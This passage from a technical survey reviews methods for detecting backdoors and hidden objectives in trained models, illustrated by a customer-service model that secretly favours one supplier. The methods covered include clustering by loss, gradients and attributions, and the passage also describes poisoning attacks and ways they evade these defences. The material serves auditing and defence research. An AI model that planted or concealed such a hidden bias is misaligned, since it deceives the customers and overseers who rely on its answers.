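3. Compute the loss on all 1,000 conversations and average it with the losses from earlier passes.
4. Keep the 375 conversations with the lowest loss.
5. Go back to step 1 with the smaller set, keeping 250 on the next pass and 125 after that.
6. Put the final 125 aside and start again with the other 875.

Small imbalances grow from pass to pass. If only 10 of the 50 biased conversations are among the first 375, they make up 2.7% of the next sample instead of 5%. The model then learns less of the favouritism, its loss on biased conversations rises relative to the rest, and most of the 10 drop out. In a later round, the biased share can instead grow, once the easiest ordinary conversations have gone.

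The auditor chooses the group size, and a rare hidden task may have too few inputs to fill a group. Fifty biased conversations can't fill a group of 125, so at best they share one with 75 ordinary conversations. The same was true in the CIFAR-10 tests, where each group held about 6,000 images and the standard attacks planted between 250 and 1,000. The practical algorithm therefore doesn't produce the unmixed groups that the theorem describes.

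The auditor still has to identify the suspicious groups, and Jin and colleagues do this by a vote. They train a separate model on each group and test it on the others. A model votes for a group if it gets more than half of the group's examples right, and its vote is weighted by the size of the group it trained on. A group passes if it gets more than half of the total votes. If seven of the eight groups held only ordinary conversations and one held only biased ones, 875 of the 1,000 votes would go against the biased group.

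Jin and colleagues prove that the vote picks out the clean groups if each group is all clean or all planted, at least half of the data is clean, and a model trained on clean data gets most other clean examples right but no more than half of the planted ones. In their experiments, the models voted on individual images instead of groups. An image stayed in the dataset if the most common vote matched its label, or if its loss was in the lower half for its class.

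For the supplier model, the vote would depend on how often models trained on ordinary conversations disagree with the biased replies. If the favoured part really was the best choice for 15 of the 50 customers, those 15 conversations would probably pass. The auditor would also need a rule for when a written reply counts as a match, because Jin and colleagues tested only image classifiers.

### How well incompatibility clustering works

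The defence brought the attack's success rate below 1% in 134 of 165 scenarios. The rate was already below 1% without any defence in 29 scenarios, so the defence stopped 105 of the 136 attacks that would otherwise have worked. It stopped 22 of the 24 attacks of the standard kind, which Tran and colleagues also used, while the next best defence, activation clustering, stopped five. Such comparisons depend partly on how long the final network trains. When Jin and colleagues doubled the training time, spectral signatures stopped nine of the 24 attacks instead of one.

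Accuracy on ordinary CIFAR-10 images fell to 91%, compared with 93% for a network trained on clean data. On traffic signs, it stayed at about 94%.

The method stopped only 12 of 24 attacks that blended a larger picture, such as a peace sign, into CIFAR-10 images. It stopped 8 of 12 attacks that planted images in every class at once. In the worst of these, the attacker altered 10,000 images and the method missed 9,027. Jin and colleagues also tested an attacker who first runs the algorithm on clean data, then spreads the planted images evenly over the resulting groups. The defence worked in 20 of 24 cases.

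Unlike spectral signatures, this method did better when planted examples were rarer, succeeding in 50 of 55 scenarios with 5% of a class poisoned and in 36 of 55 with 20%. On CIFAR-10, 5% of one class is only 0.5% of the dataset. This is encouraging for rare objectives, but checking the examples it removes would be slow. When the attack labelled 250 planes as birds, the method removed 227 of them along with 3,761 ordinary images. An auditor who checked 50 of the removed images at random would expect to find about three planted ones.

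### Examples that the model learns early

Some methods use how fast the loss falls. One defence that Jin and colleagues tested for comparison removes the examples with the highest loss, which makes sense if mislabelled examples are hard to learn. It did worse than activation clustering, perhaps because backdoors are often easy to learn.

In *Anti-Backdoor Learning*, Li, Koren and colleagues (2021) tested nine attacks, each time training a network on CIFAR-10 with 10% of the images poisoned. The average loss always fell faster on the poisoned images than on the clean ones. For six of the attacks, the loss on the poisoned images was almost zero after two passes through the data. A trigger that always goes with one label is easier to learn than the difference between a cat and a dog. The loss on poisoned images also fell faster when the attack was more effective.

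Simply removing the images with the lowest loss doesn't work. Some planted images keep a high loss even when the average is low, and a few attacks succeed with as few as 50 or 100 planted images. If training goes on for long enough, many clean images also reach a low loss. Li and colleagues therefore hold the clean images back with a modified training objective:

sign(loss − γ) × loss, with γ = 0.5

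While the loss on an image is above 0.5, training reduces it as usual. Once it falls below 0.5, meaning the network gives the label a probability above about 0.61, training pushes it back up. The loss on clean images hovers around this threshold, while the loss on many planted ones falls so quickly that it gets well below it. After 20 of the 100 passes, Li and colleagues isolate the 1% of images with the lowest loss. For the rest of the training, they train the network to get these images wrong and the others right.

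Across ten attacks on CIFAR-10, the method cut the average attack success rate from 98% to 8%. The rate stayed higher for attacks that blend a faint picture over the whole image (16%), attacks whose triggers vary from image to image (18%) and a composite attack (30%). Li and colleagues suspect that blended triggers are hard to isolate because clean photographs can contain similar patterns.

An auditor could read the isolated 1% instead of making the network unlearn it, but that 1% may leave out examples of a hidden objective that is not easy to learn. To favour its supplier, the customer-service model has to detect when the supplier is relevant, compare that supplier's parts with others and write a plausible reply. The loss on biased conversations might then fall more slowly than the loss on ordinary ones, and the isolated 1% might consist of order confirmations and other routine messages.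 An attacker could also slow the learning deliberately. *Mitigating Backdoors via Decoy Shortcuts and Knowledge Decoupling* (2026) describes an attack that does this by adjusting the trigger on each planted image, and the resulting backdoor worked 99.99% of the time.

Later methods revise the split during training. According to *Robust Backdoor Removal by Reconstructing Trigger-Activated Changes in Latent Representation* (2025), one successor to anti-backdoor learning repeatedly redivides the data into clean and poisoned pools, and another gradually removes false positives from the isolated group.

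Zhao and Wressnegger (2025), in *Two Sides of the Same Coin*, describe the backdoor as a "secondary task" and train a model to be as good at it as possible. They first train a model normally and take the half of the data with the lowest loss, which contains most of the planted images. They then train a new model to do well on that half and badly on the other, use it to divide the whole dataset again, and repeat. After about ten rounds, the model specialises in the backdoor and gives most ordinary images a high loss. Ordinary images that already belong to the attacker's chosen class are still grouped with the planted ones, so the method uses a less specialised model from the first round to separate them.

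With one network on CIFAR-10, this method caught an average of 99.7% of the planted images across six attacks, and about two-thirds of the images it flagged were planted. That would be a much better group to inspect than the one from incompatibility clustering. But in most of these attacks, planted images made up 10% of the dataset, 20 times the share in Jin and colleagues' smallest standard attacks. Zhao and Wressnegger also retested anti-backdoor learning. It had no effect on blended triggers in a larger collection of photographs, and on CIFAR-10 an attack that slightly warps the image still succeeded 56% of the time.

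### Grouping examples by their loss curves

If a model's loss on two examples drops at the same points in training, both examples may depend on the same newly learned skill. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025), in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training*, tested this with a small language model that was learning to add three-digit numbers. They recorded the loss on 5,000 digits of its answers at frequent intervals during training and clustered the resulting curves. The clusters largely matched the position of the digit in the answer, such as hundreds or tens. The clusters did not separate digits that required carrying a one from those that didn't. Even in the best cluster, only 51% of the digits involved carrying.

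Carrying does affect the loss, but a single curve adds together the effects of everything the model learns. Kangaslahti and colleagues separate these effects with a method called POLCA (projection-oriented loss change allocation). The model's parameters define a point in a space with one dimension per parameter, and each training step moves the point. POLCA selects a limited number of directions in this space, chosen because the slope of the loss changes most sharply along them. It then estimates how much of the change in each example's loss comes from movement along each direction. For an example x, a direction b and parameters θ at step t, the main term is

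⟨b, ∇L(x; θₜ)⟩ × ⟨b, θₜ₊₁ − θₜ⟩

POLCA takes the rate at which the loss on an example x changes as the model moves along a direction b, multiplies it by the distance moved, and adds a small correction for curvature. Summing the results over training gives each example a separate curve for every direction. Kangaslahti and colleagues cluster the curves one direction at a time.

Suppose the loss falls by 0.30 on both an ordinary conversation and a biased one during the same stretch of training. On the ordinary one, the whole fall comes from a direction related to product knowledge. On the biased one, 0.20 comes from that direction and 0.10 from another, related to favouring the supplier. POLCA would distinguish the two conversations even though their plain loss curves are identical.

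In the addition test, 97% of the digits in POLCA's best cluster involved carrying. The cluster contained about three-quarters of the carries, excluding examples the clustering had discarded as outliers. Carrying is more like a second task learned alongside the first than a backdoor is, because it has no fixed trigger and overlaps with other skills, but it is a useful part of addition that nobody tried to hide. Kangaslahti and colleagues also found the best cluster by checking clusters from 50 directions against the known answer. An auditor looking for an unknown objective couldn't do this.

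They also applied POLCA to a model trained on English Wikipedia. Of the 26 directions they kept, 22 had at least one cluster with a simple grammatical description, such as predicting "to" or "from" after the first clause of a sentence. Clustering the plain loss curves found only one relatively simple skill, continuing nouns that are split into several tokens. The automatic labels relied on parts of speech, so they would not have revealed a preference for a supplier.

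### What these methods need

All these methods need training data that still contains the hidden-task examples. So does the gradient-based *GradSentry*, which therefore doesn't suit audits of a finished model. Most of the methods also need substantial extra training or control over the original run. For CIFAR-10, Jin and colleagues trained a model on each of 24 groups. Anti-backdoor learning changes the training objective from the start. Zhao and Wressnegger's method took 0.95 hours on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.52 for ordinary training.

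POLCA needs copies of the model, called checkpoints, saved at short intervals during training. Its largest test used a model with 40 million parameters, and Kangaslahti and colleagues warn that saving checkpoints so often may not be feasible for larger models. The choice of directions may be easier to simplify. With random directions, the best cluster still consisted of 90% carries, although far fewer clusters showed skills emerging late in training.

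The company that trained the supplier model might be able to meet these requirements, but an outside auditor usually couldn't. Even the company could meet them only if the favouritism came from particular training examples. If the model learned it through trial and error, for instance because a reward system gave higher scores for sales, there might be no fixed set of biased replies to sort.

### Objectives that help with the main task

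Incompatibility is a much more natural assumption for a backdoor that gives an image the wrong label than for an objective that the model pursues by doing its job well. The 50 biased conversations also teach the model to greet customers, read part numbers and explain delivery times. These skills help with ordinary messages, so training on the 50 conversations could easily reduce the loss on the other 950.

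The bias may also have little effect on the loss. Suppose a reply has 200 word fragments and the bias affects five of them. If a model trained on ordinary conversations has a loss of 3.0 on each of those five instead of 0.7, the average over the whole reply rises by only about 0.06. Differences in length, topic and phrasing could easily change the average by more than that.

Ordinary examples can even help a model learn a hidden behaviour. In *Homeopathic Learning*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) told a copy of Qwen3-8B, a small language model, to answer only in German and had it write 5,000 lists of numbers for a user called Michael. A second copy trained on these lists never answered in German. When they added to the training data 100,000 lists that the model had written for other users without the German instruction, the second copy answered in German 72% of the time if the prompt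 mentioned Michael, and never otherwise.

Clarke and colleagues attribute this to contrast. In the planted lists, the name and the number task always occur together, so training tends to link German to the task. The ordinary lists show that German doesn't go with the task, which leaves the name as the cue. They found the same effect in a network that reads handwritten digits. They put a white patch on 500 images of the digits 0 to 4 and labelled them all as 7. The network then read 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s as 7s. Adding 9,000 correctly labelled images of the digits 0 to 4 without the patch raised this to 60.5%.

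These results don't directly contradict Jin and colleagues, who measure the error on the planted examples. The patch worked almost every time on the digits 0 to 4 with or without the extra images, but the ordinary data changed how far the behaviour spread to other digits. The results do show that ordinary and hidden-task examples can reinforce each other, which matters even after an auditor has found a suspicious group. Training a fresh model on that group alone is an obvious way to learn what it teaches, but may not reveal the hidden behaviour. A model trained only on the 5,000 number lists would have kept answering in English.

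## Can gradients show which inputs rely on the same computation?

Two examples can have the same loss for different reasons, but their gradients may differ. If their gradients point the same way, the model probably uses the same parameters to handle both inputs, so an auditor might be able to group inputs by computation without knowing the hidden task.

### Comparing two gradients

For an input x with target output y, the per-example gradient is g = ∇L(θ; x, y), where θ stands for the model's parameters. It has one entry per parameter. The usual way to compare two gradients is their cosine similarity:

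cos(A, B) = (g_A · g_B) / (‖g_A‖ ‖g_B‖)

The cosine similarity of two gradients is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are perpendicular and −1 if they are opposite. It does not depend on their lengths, which is useful because the gradient is short for any example the model already predicts well.

Suppose the supplier model had only two parameters, and the gradients for three of its replies were A = (3, 4), B = (4, 3) and C = (4, −3). Each gradient has length 5.

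| Pair | Dot product | Cosine similarity |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | 12 + 12 = 24 | 24/25 = 0.96 |
| B and C | 16 − 9 = 7 | 7/25 = 0.28 |
| A and C | 12 − 12 = 0 | 0 |

To reduce the loss on A, training moves the parameters a small step against A's gradient, such as −0.01 × (3, 4) = (−0.03, −0.04). Learning from A in this way lowers the loss on A by about 0.25 and also lowers the loss on B by about 0.24, but it doesn't change the loss on C.

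In *Input Similarity from the Neural Network Perspective*, Charpiat, Girard and colleagues (2021) explain how similar gradients relate to shared computation. In a simple network, the gradient of the output with respect to a connection's weight is the activation entering the connection multiplied by the receiving neuron's influence on the output. Two inputs have similar gradients if they produce similar activations and those activations affect the output in similar ways. Charpiat and colleagues prove that if the gradients of the output are identical for two inputs, every activation that affects the output is also identical. Clustering activations directly counts those that hardly affect the output as much as those that determine it.

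The proof doesn't fully cover language models. It assumes a network that has a single output and uses each parameter in only one place, whereas a language model applies the same parameters to every word. Its gradient adds up the effects of all the words, so different effects can produce similar gradients. The proof also concerns the gradient of the output, not of the loss. Charpiat and colleagues warn that loss gradients depend on the labels and the training criterion as well as the network. If an auditor paired the same customer message with a biased target reply and then a neutral one, the loss gradients would differ even though the model had processed the message identically.

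### Quanta Discovery from Gradients

Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, proposed that a language model's abilities consist of separate skills or pieces of knowledge, which they call quanta. To look for them, they grouped individual predictions by gradient:

1. Compute the gradient of the loss on each prediction of a single word fragment.
2. Scale every gradient to length 1 and make it a row of a matrix, A.
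3. Multiply A by its transpose. The result, C = AAᵀ, contains the cosine similarity of every pair.
4. Convert each cosine into an angular similarity between 0 and 1, using 1 − arccos(C)/π.
5. Apply spectral clustering to the table of similarities.

Spectral clustering treats the predictions as points joined by links, with stronger links between more similar predictions. It looks for groups with strong links inside them and weak links to the rest. It computes eigenvectors of a matrix built from the links, uses them to give each point new coordinates, and runs k-means on those coordinates. For the three replies above, the link strengths are 0.91 (A and B), 0.59 (B and C) and 0.50 (A and C), so a split into two groups would put A with B and leave C on its own.

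Michaud and colleagues used the method to sort 10,000 predictions into 400 groups. The predictions came from a model with 19 million parameters, not counting its embeddings. They used only predictions with a loss below 0.1, meaning the model gave the right fragment a probability of at least 90%. They reasoned that if a model can't make a prediction, it has no mechanism for making it that could be used to group it. They also left out the gradients of the input and output layers because these might reflect the text more than the computation.

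Many, but not all, of the groups were coherent. Most contained predictions of the same fragment, usually for an identifiable reason. In some, the predictions followed a more abstract rule, such as continuing a numbered sequence, where the predicted numbers differed between examples.

The method assumes that each prediction uses only one skill, which Michaud and colleagues call "likely unrealistic". When they compared models of different sizes, the loss on most fragments fell at several sizes, which suggests that several skills contributed. In an artificial task of 500 separate subtasks, where the assumption held, gradients were more similar within a subtask than between subtasks, but the group sizes still didn't match the subtasks' known frequencies. Michaud and colleagues describe their method as neither very principled nor scalable. *What do Language Models Learn and When?* (2026) reports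 that the groups it finds often don't correspond to interpretable skills.

Both problems would affect an audit of the supplier model. A biased reply also draws on grammar, product knowledge and politeness, so it doesn't depend on a single skill. If the 1,000 replies have 200 fragments each and the bias affects five fragments in each of 50 replies, the auditor has to find 250 fragments among 200,000. The similarity table would have 40 billion entries, 400 times as many as in the original experiment.

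A related method can handle more data because it links each prediction only to its nearest neighbours. In *Towards Spectroscopy*, Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026) measured how the parts of a small language model respond when a particular prediction gets more weight in the training data. They clustered 780,000 predictions this way and found 510 interpretable groups, including sentence openings, exponents in mathematics and commas in lists of email addresses. Half of the groups matched features that another interpretability technique had found. The groups all reflect ordinary structure in text, and the study didn't include a hidden objective.

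### Gradient Atoms

A method that lets each example draw on several skills is more realistic. *Gradient Atoms* (Rosser, 2026) breaks each training example's gradient into a few components shared with other examples. The aim is to find behaviours that nobody thought to ask about, which is close to what an auditor needs.

Rosser fine-tuned Gemma-3, a 4-billion-parameter chat model, on 5,000 instructions with responses, training only 2.2 million added parameters. Rosser then computed a gradient for each example and compressed it to 6,800 numbers. The compression also evens out the directions in parameter space, much as SPECTRE's whitening does for activations. Otherwise, the directions along which small changes affect the loss most would dominate.

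The next step is sparse dictionary learning, which looks for a set of directions, called atoms, such that a few of them are enough to approximate any one gradient:

gᵢ ≈ αᵢ₁d₁ + αᵢ₂d₂ + … + αᵢ₅₀₀d₅₀₀

Here gᵢ is the compressed gradient of example i, scaled to length 1, and each d is an atom. Most of the coefficients α are zero, and a penalty on non-zero coefficients controls how sparse they are. With a penalty of 0.01, a typical atom was active in about 2,500 examples and blended unrelated patterns. A penalty of 1 made every coefficient zero. Rosser used 0.1, which gave about 100 examples per atom.

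Rosser then scored each atom's coherence, which is the average cosine similarity between the full gradients of the 20 examples that use the atom most. Of the 500 atoms, 5 scored above 0.5 and 43 (including those 5) scored above 0.1. Rosser regards most of the rest as noise or overly broad mixtures. The five most coherent atoms corresponded to short factual answers (0.73), correcting grammar (0.67), yes/no questions (0.65), simple arithmetic (0.64) and sorting items into categories (0.61).

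Atoms followed the type of task more than the topic. Questions about history and science shared an atom if both called for a one-word answer, while bulleted and numbered lists had separate atoms. This helps an auditor because topics are less likely to obscure a difference in computation, which was a problem for clustering activations. But the supplier model's 50 biased replies might share an atom with many ordinary replies, because both recommend a part.

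To test whether atoms affect behaviour, Rosser converted five of them back into changes to the model's parameters and added or subtracted these at five strengths. Rosser then used simple pattern matching to count how often the behaviour appeared in answers to 100 questions.

| Behaviour | Coherence of the atom | Before steering | Highest after steering | Lowest after steering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
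| Yes/no answers | 0.65 | 39% | 51% | 0% |
| Writing code | 0.20 | 42% | 58% | 28% |
| Asking for missing input | 0.11 | 50% | 55% | 0% |
| Bulleted lists | 0.10 | 33% | 94% | 0% |
| Numbered lists | 0.10 | 58% | 59% | 8% |

So atoms can affect behaviour even when their coherence is low. The atom for bulleted lists had the largest effect, with a coherence of only 0.10. However, these figures are the most extreme results across ten settings, and the yes/no atom made the model incoherent at high strengths, so some of the drops to zero may reflect general damage to the model. Steering could still help an auditor who finds a suspicious atom, since strengthening it might make a subtle preference obvious.

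Rosser didn't plant a hidden behaviour, so the experiment can't show whether the method would have found one. None of the atoms Rosser describes corresponds to a behaviour that someone had concealed. The 50 most coherent atoms are described as ordinary tasks and formats, such as writing emails, summarising and producing database queries. The most surprising are two atoms for replying "Please provide the input" when an instruction is incomplete, which is a habit the model picked up from its training data rather than a second goal.

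An atom for database queries and other technical expressions ranked among the top 50 despite being active in only nine of the 5,000 examples, which is encouraging for detecting rare objectives. But Rosser cautions that 5,000 examples may not cover rare behaviours and that the atoms capture types of task, not "fine-grained semantic preferences". A bias towards one supplier is that kind of preference. Unlike POLCA, the method doesn't need checkpoints saved during training, and Rosser's calculation took about 25 minutes.

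### Recovering known sources in mixed data

Gradient clustering can be very accurate when a dataset contains a few clearly different kinds of example. In *Mode-Conditioning Unlocks Superior Test-Time Scaling*, Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan (2025) mixed math solutions written by two language models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. They then clustered a smaller model's gradients on these solutions, without using labels for which model wrote each one.

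The clusters matched the true authors with an F1 score of 98.7%. F1 is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of examples assigned to a group that belong there) and recall (the share of a group's true members that the method finds). But the two authors' styles differ throughout a long solution, so every gradient contains much evidence about who wrote it, whereas a biased reply might differ from an ordinary one in only a few words.

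Wu, Goyal and Raghunathan also clustered a general collection of mathematical problems for which nobody knew the right groups. Training with these clusters increased a model's chance of finding a correct solution in repeated attempts by up to 10%. The clusters evidently captured something useful, but an auditor can't learn from better performance what the members of a group have in common.

### Finding planted examples

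Defences against backdoors use gradients for a simpler task, identifying which training examples are planted. *Gracefully Filtering Backdoor Samples for Generative Large Language Models without Retraining* (Wu, Cheng and colleagues, 2024) introduced GraCeFul, which runs before the model is fine-tuned on the suspect data. For each example, GraCeFul uses the gradient of the output layer, which is a large table of numbers. The output layer turns the model's final activations into a score for every word fragment in its vocabulary.

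GraCeFul applies a discrete cosine transform to the table, rewriting it as a sum of slow- and fast-varying waves, as JPEG compression does with an image. GraCeFul uses waves because earlier work that analysed training this way found evidence that models learn backdoors faster than ordinary behaviour. It keeps only the slowest-varying 1/64 of the result and reduces that to 32 numbers per example.

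Hierarchical clustering then starts with each example in its own group and repeatedly merges the most similar groups until two remain. GraCeFul discards the smaller group, on the assumption that an attacker would plant only a minority of the examples.

*GradSentry*, published in May 2026, again uses the gradient of the output layer, but scores each example separately to avoid the problems of clustering. Clustering is unreliable when there are too few examples to form stable groups, and slow when there are many, because the number of comparisons grows with the square of the number of examples. It can also pick the wrong group if planted examples are in the majority.

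The score measures how evenly the gradient spreads over different directions. GradSentry takes the 16 largest singular values of the gradient table, divides each by their total to get shares p₁ to p₁₆, and computes

H = −(p₁ log p₁ + … + p₁₆ log p₁₆) / log 16

If one direction accounts for the whole gradient, H is 0. If four directions contribute equally, H is 0.5, and if all 16 do, H is 1. According to the paper, planted examples score higher because they have to preserve normal behaviour and teach the backdoor at the same time. GradSentry looks for a valley between a low peak and a high one in the distribution of scores, and treats examples above the valley as planted. If there is no clear valley, it uses a cut-off of 0.7.

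The main tests of both methods used Llama-2-7B and four question-and-answer datasets, with 10% of the examples planted. The triggers were rare words, a fixed sentence or a combination of words. GradSentry's tests also used questions rewritten in the style of the Bible.

| Method | Recall on WebQA | F1 on WebQA | Recall on the other three | F1 on the other three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GraCeFul | 87–89% | 93–94% | 98–100% | 99–100% |
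| GradSentry | 100% | 70–73% | 100% | 97–99.9% |

On WebQA, GraCeFul missed about one in every eight or nine planted examples, but its figures imply that everything it flagged was planted. GradSentry found every planted example, but only a little over half of the examples it flagged were planted. A defender might therefore prefer GradSentry, while an auditor who plans to read the flagged examples might prefer GraCeFul, because it flags fewer examples and a larger share of them are planted.

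GraCeFul's results depend on the data. *GradSentry* reports that on a version of WebQA with no planted examples, GraCeFul set aside nearly half the data, while GradSentry set aside 11%. *Detecting Stealthy Backdoor Samples based on Intra-class Distance for Large Language Models* tested GraCeFul on two translation datasets, with poisoning rates of 1% to 5%. In one dataset, GraCeFul caught 84–100% of the planted examples. In the other, it caught 98% when the trigger was a sentence structure, 49% when it was a rare word, and 34% when it was a pair of interjections.

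In *GradSentry*'s own tests, recall stayed at 100% for every poisoning rate from 1% to 90%, but average F1 was 82% at rates of 5% or less. Recall also stayed at 100% against an attacker who knew how the method worked and padded the planted examples with normal text.

### What the detection rates measure

GraCeFul and GradSentry both use gradients to examine the training data before the model has learned from it. At that point the model has no backdoor, so the gradients show how it would have to change to learn the planted examples. An auditor can use these methods to find examples that would teach the model something unusual, but their high detection rates on planted examples don't show that a model with a hidden objective processes hidden-task inputs differently.

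The methods may also be detecting the attacker's stock response. *GradSentry* gives the output layer's gradient as

Σ (pₜ − eₜ) hₜᵀ

where the sum runs over the word fragments in the target text. At fragment t, pₜ is the list of probabilities that the model predicted, eₜ has a 1 for the correct fragment and 0 for all others, and hₜ holds the final activations. In the main tests of both methods, every planted answer ended with the same invitation to click on a link. The same surprising fragments therefore contributed to every planted gradient, whatever the trigger was.

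Length may also affect H, because each fragment adds one term to the sum, and a sum of n such terms has at most n non-zero singular values. If the loss covers only the answer, a two-fragment answer can't have an H above 0.25. Adding the invitation raises this limit considerably, so a long harmless answer might also look suspicious.

The methods work better at the output layer than at earlier layers, which fits this explanation. GraCeFul stopped the backdoors when it used gradients from the last layer, but they still worked 60–99% of the time when it used gradients from the first. GradSentry also did best at the output layer, and it flagged nearly everything at many of the earlier layers. Michaud and colleagues excluded the output layer because its gradients may reflect the text more than the computation. The supplier model has no stock response for these methods to detect.

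### From known skills to an unknown objective

The experiments on skills are closer to what an auditor needs, because they group examples by what the model does with them. But the skills they recovered are common and affect most of a response, while a hidden objective may change only a small part of it. Suppose each reply's gradient has an ordinary part of length 10, and the gradients of biased replies also share a part of length 2 that is perpendicular to all the ordinary parts. If two biased replies do unrelated tasks and their ordinary parts are perpendicular, their cosine similarity is 4/104, or about 0.04. If a biased reply and an unbiased one do similar tasks and their ordinary parts have a cosine similarity of 0.5, their overall similarity is about 0.49. Clustering would therefore group the replies by task and scatter the biased ones across clusters.

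Splitting gradients into components, as Rosser does, could in principle recover the shared part even when it is small. A direct test would be to add a subtle preference to a small share of the training examples and see whether the method finds a separate component for it. Until someone runs this test, the method's ability to find arithmetic or bulleted lists is only weak evidence that it would find a bias towards one supplier.

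Better evidence that hidden behaviours leave a trace in a model's parameters comes from a method that doesn't group inputs. In *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026) trained models on examples of a suspected behaviour while allowing only a fraction of the trainable parameters to change. They expected a model that already had the behaviour to learn it more easily. With 10–20% of the trainable parameters updated, the method clearly distinguished seven *AuditBench* models from the ordinary model they were built on.

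The auditor has to supply the examples, so they need some idea of the hidden behaviour, but the examples don't have to match it exactly. For a model with a hidden hostility to AI regulation, Kane and colleagues used replies that dismissed internal safety checks and urged rapid deployment. If a group of inputs led an auditor to suspect that the customer-service model favoured a supplier, the auditor could write 200 openly biased replies and test whether the model learned from them faster than a comparable model did.

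## Can inputs be grouped by the reasons behind the model's answers?

Besides comparing gradients, an auditor can use attribution methods, which estimate how much each piece of a message, or each feature inside the model, contributed to a reply. If the supplier model recommends the same part to two customers, to one because it fits their machine and to the other because of who makes it, the replies may look alike while the attributions differ.

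### Dividing up the responsibility for an answer

One common method is layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP). It starts with a number that the model outputs, such as its score for the answer "horse", and works backwards. Each neuron's share goes to the neurons that fed into it, in proportion to what they contributed:

Rᵢ = Σⱼ (zᵢⱼ / Σₖ zₖⱼ) × Rⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is what neuron i contributed to neuron j, and Rⱼ is neuron j's share of the score. Suppose a recommendation has a score of 6, of which one neuron contributed 4 and another 2. If the first neuron got three-quarters of its input from the supplier's name and a quarter from the part number, it passes back 3 to the name and 1 to the number. If the second got half from each, it passes back 1 to each. The supplier's name ends up with 4 and the part number with 2, which add up to the original score.

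With invented figures, three messages that lead to the same recommendation might have these attributions:

| Message | Fit with the machine | Price | Supplier's name | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4.0 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 6 |
| B | 3.5 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 6 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.5 | 4.5 | 6 |

A and B are 0.7 apart, while A and C are 5.1 apart, so clustering would put C in its own group. Activations might not separate them so clearly, because they include features that are active but have no effect on the score, whereas an attribution gives those features a share of about zero.

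The auditor has to decide which output to explain. For an image classifier, the obvious choice is the score for the chosen class. For the supplier model, it could be the score for the name of the recommended part. But when the model plays down a complaint about late delivery, the bias may be in what it leaves out, and then no single word in the reply is the right one to explain.

### Horses and source tags

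The best-known case of grouping by attribution is *Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019). Clever Hans was a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was watching its trainer's reactions. The researchers compared a deep neural network with a Fisher vector classifier, an older type of system that summarises local patterns in an image. On horse photographs from a standard collection, average precision was almost equal, at 81.6% for the neural network and 80.5% for the Fisher vector classifier.

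They then made heatmaps, which colour each pixel by how much it contributed to the classifier's answer. The neural network relied on the horse and rider. The Fisher vector classifier relied mostly on a source tag, a copyright notice in a corner of about a fifth of the horse images. When the researchers edited out the tag, the classifier no longer recognised the horse. When they added the tag to a picture of a sports car, the classifier labelled it "horse".

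The researchers had noticed the tag by looking at individual heatmaps, which is too slow for a large dataset. Their method for whole datasets, Spectral Relevance Analysis (SpRAy), works as follows:

1. Compute an LRP heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the horses.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
3. Group them with spectral clustering.
4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to judge how many groups there are.
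5. Inspect the groups.

Step 4 helps with a weakness of k-means, which returns as many groups as the user requests, whether or not the data contains that many. If the heatmaps form four well-separated groups, the four smallest eigenvalues are close to zero and the fifth is clearly larger. Without this jump, the auditor has less reason to believe the groups are real.

SpRAy found four strategies for recognising horses. One used the horse and rider, and another used hurdles and other signs of a riding event. The other two used the source tag, one in portrait images and one in landscape images. The source tag probably produced two groups because heatmaps record where the evidence is as well as what it is.

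SpRAy also found a shortcut that the researchers had missed when they inspected heatmaps from all 20 classes by hand. The neural network recognised some aeroplanes by the padding added around photographs to make them square. This padding was usually plain blue because the background was sky. Changing it strongly affected the network's answers.

Nobody planted either shortcut, so this evidence doesn't depend on a researcher's idea of what hidden behaviour looks like. But neither shortcut was a hidden objective. The classifier used the tag to do its stated job, recognising horses, and the tag was often enough to decide the answer. The supplier model's preference serves a different goal and may change the answer only when the decision is close.

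Schulth, Berghoff and Neu tested the idea on planted behaviour in *Detecting Backdoor Poisoning Attacks on Deep Neural Networks by Heatmap Clustering* (2022). They applied k-means to LRP heatmaps to separate poisoned images from clean ones, and this consistently worked better than clustering activations. Activation clustering also did well when the attack left the labels correct, so the advantage mattered less in that case.

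Rare or complicated reasons are harder to find. Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, used SpRAy to label groups of images in datasets where the smallest groups had eight of the 800 training images. They report that SpRAy works poorly when groups are this imbalanced or when features are complex. One of their classifiers could use gender as a clue to whether a person was blond. Gender shows up in many parts of a face, so the heatmaps didn't fall into clear groups.

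### Reasons without a fixed location

Some reasons have no specific location in the input. *Ensuring Medical AI Safety* (Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes objects in medical images, such as plasters and rulers, from slight shifts in colour or brightness between scanners. A brightness shift affects the whole image, so a heatmap can't locate it. Text has a similar problem, because customers may mention the supplier anywhere in a message, or describe a situation that activates the preference without naming anyone.

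Attributing the answer to features inside the model can avoid this. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) adds up each internal feature's relevance over the whole image, so each feature gets one number regardless of where it appears. The method then clusters these numbers across the training images and treats each cluster as a strategy. It classes a new prediction as ordinary or an outlier by comparing it with the nearest cluster's centre. This approach might have put the upright and wide source tags in a single group.

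*Sparks of Explainability* (2025) also arranges images by the importance of each concept to the model's answer. Images that end up close together share a strategy, even if their overall representations differ. The paper used this arrangement to examine images that a model had wrongly classified as lemons, and traced the errors to particular strategies.

An auditor who has found a few suspicious inputs can use them to look for more. Pahde and colleagues estimate the direction in activation space that distinguishes known examples of a bias from other inputs, and score every input by its projection onto that direction. A person checks the highest-scoring inputs and corrects the labels, and the process repeats. An auditor who had found ten of the 50 supplier messages could look for the other 40 this way, but would still have to judge whether the messages shared a bias or just a topic.

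### Critical neurons

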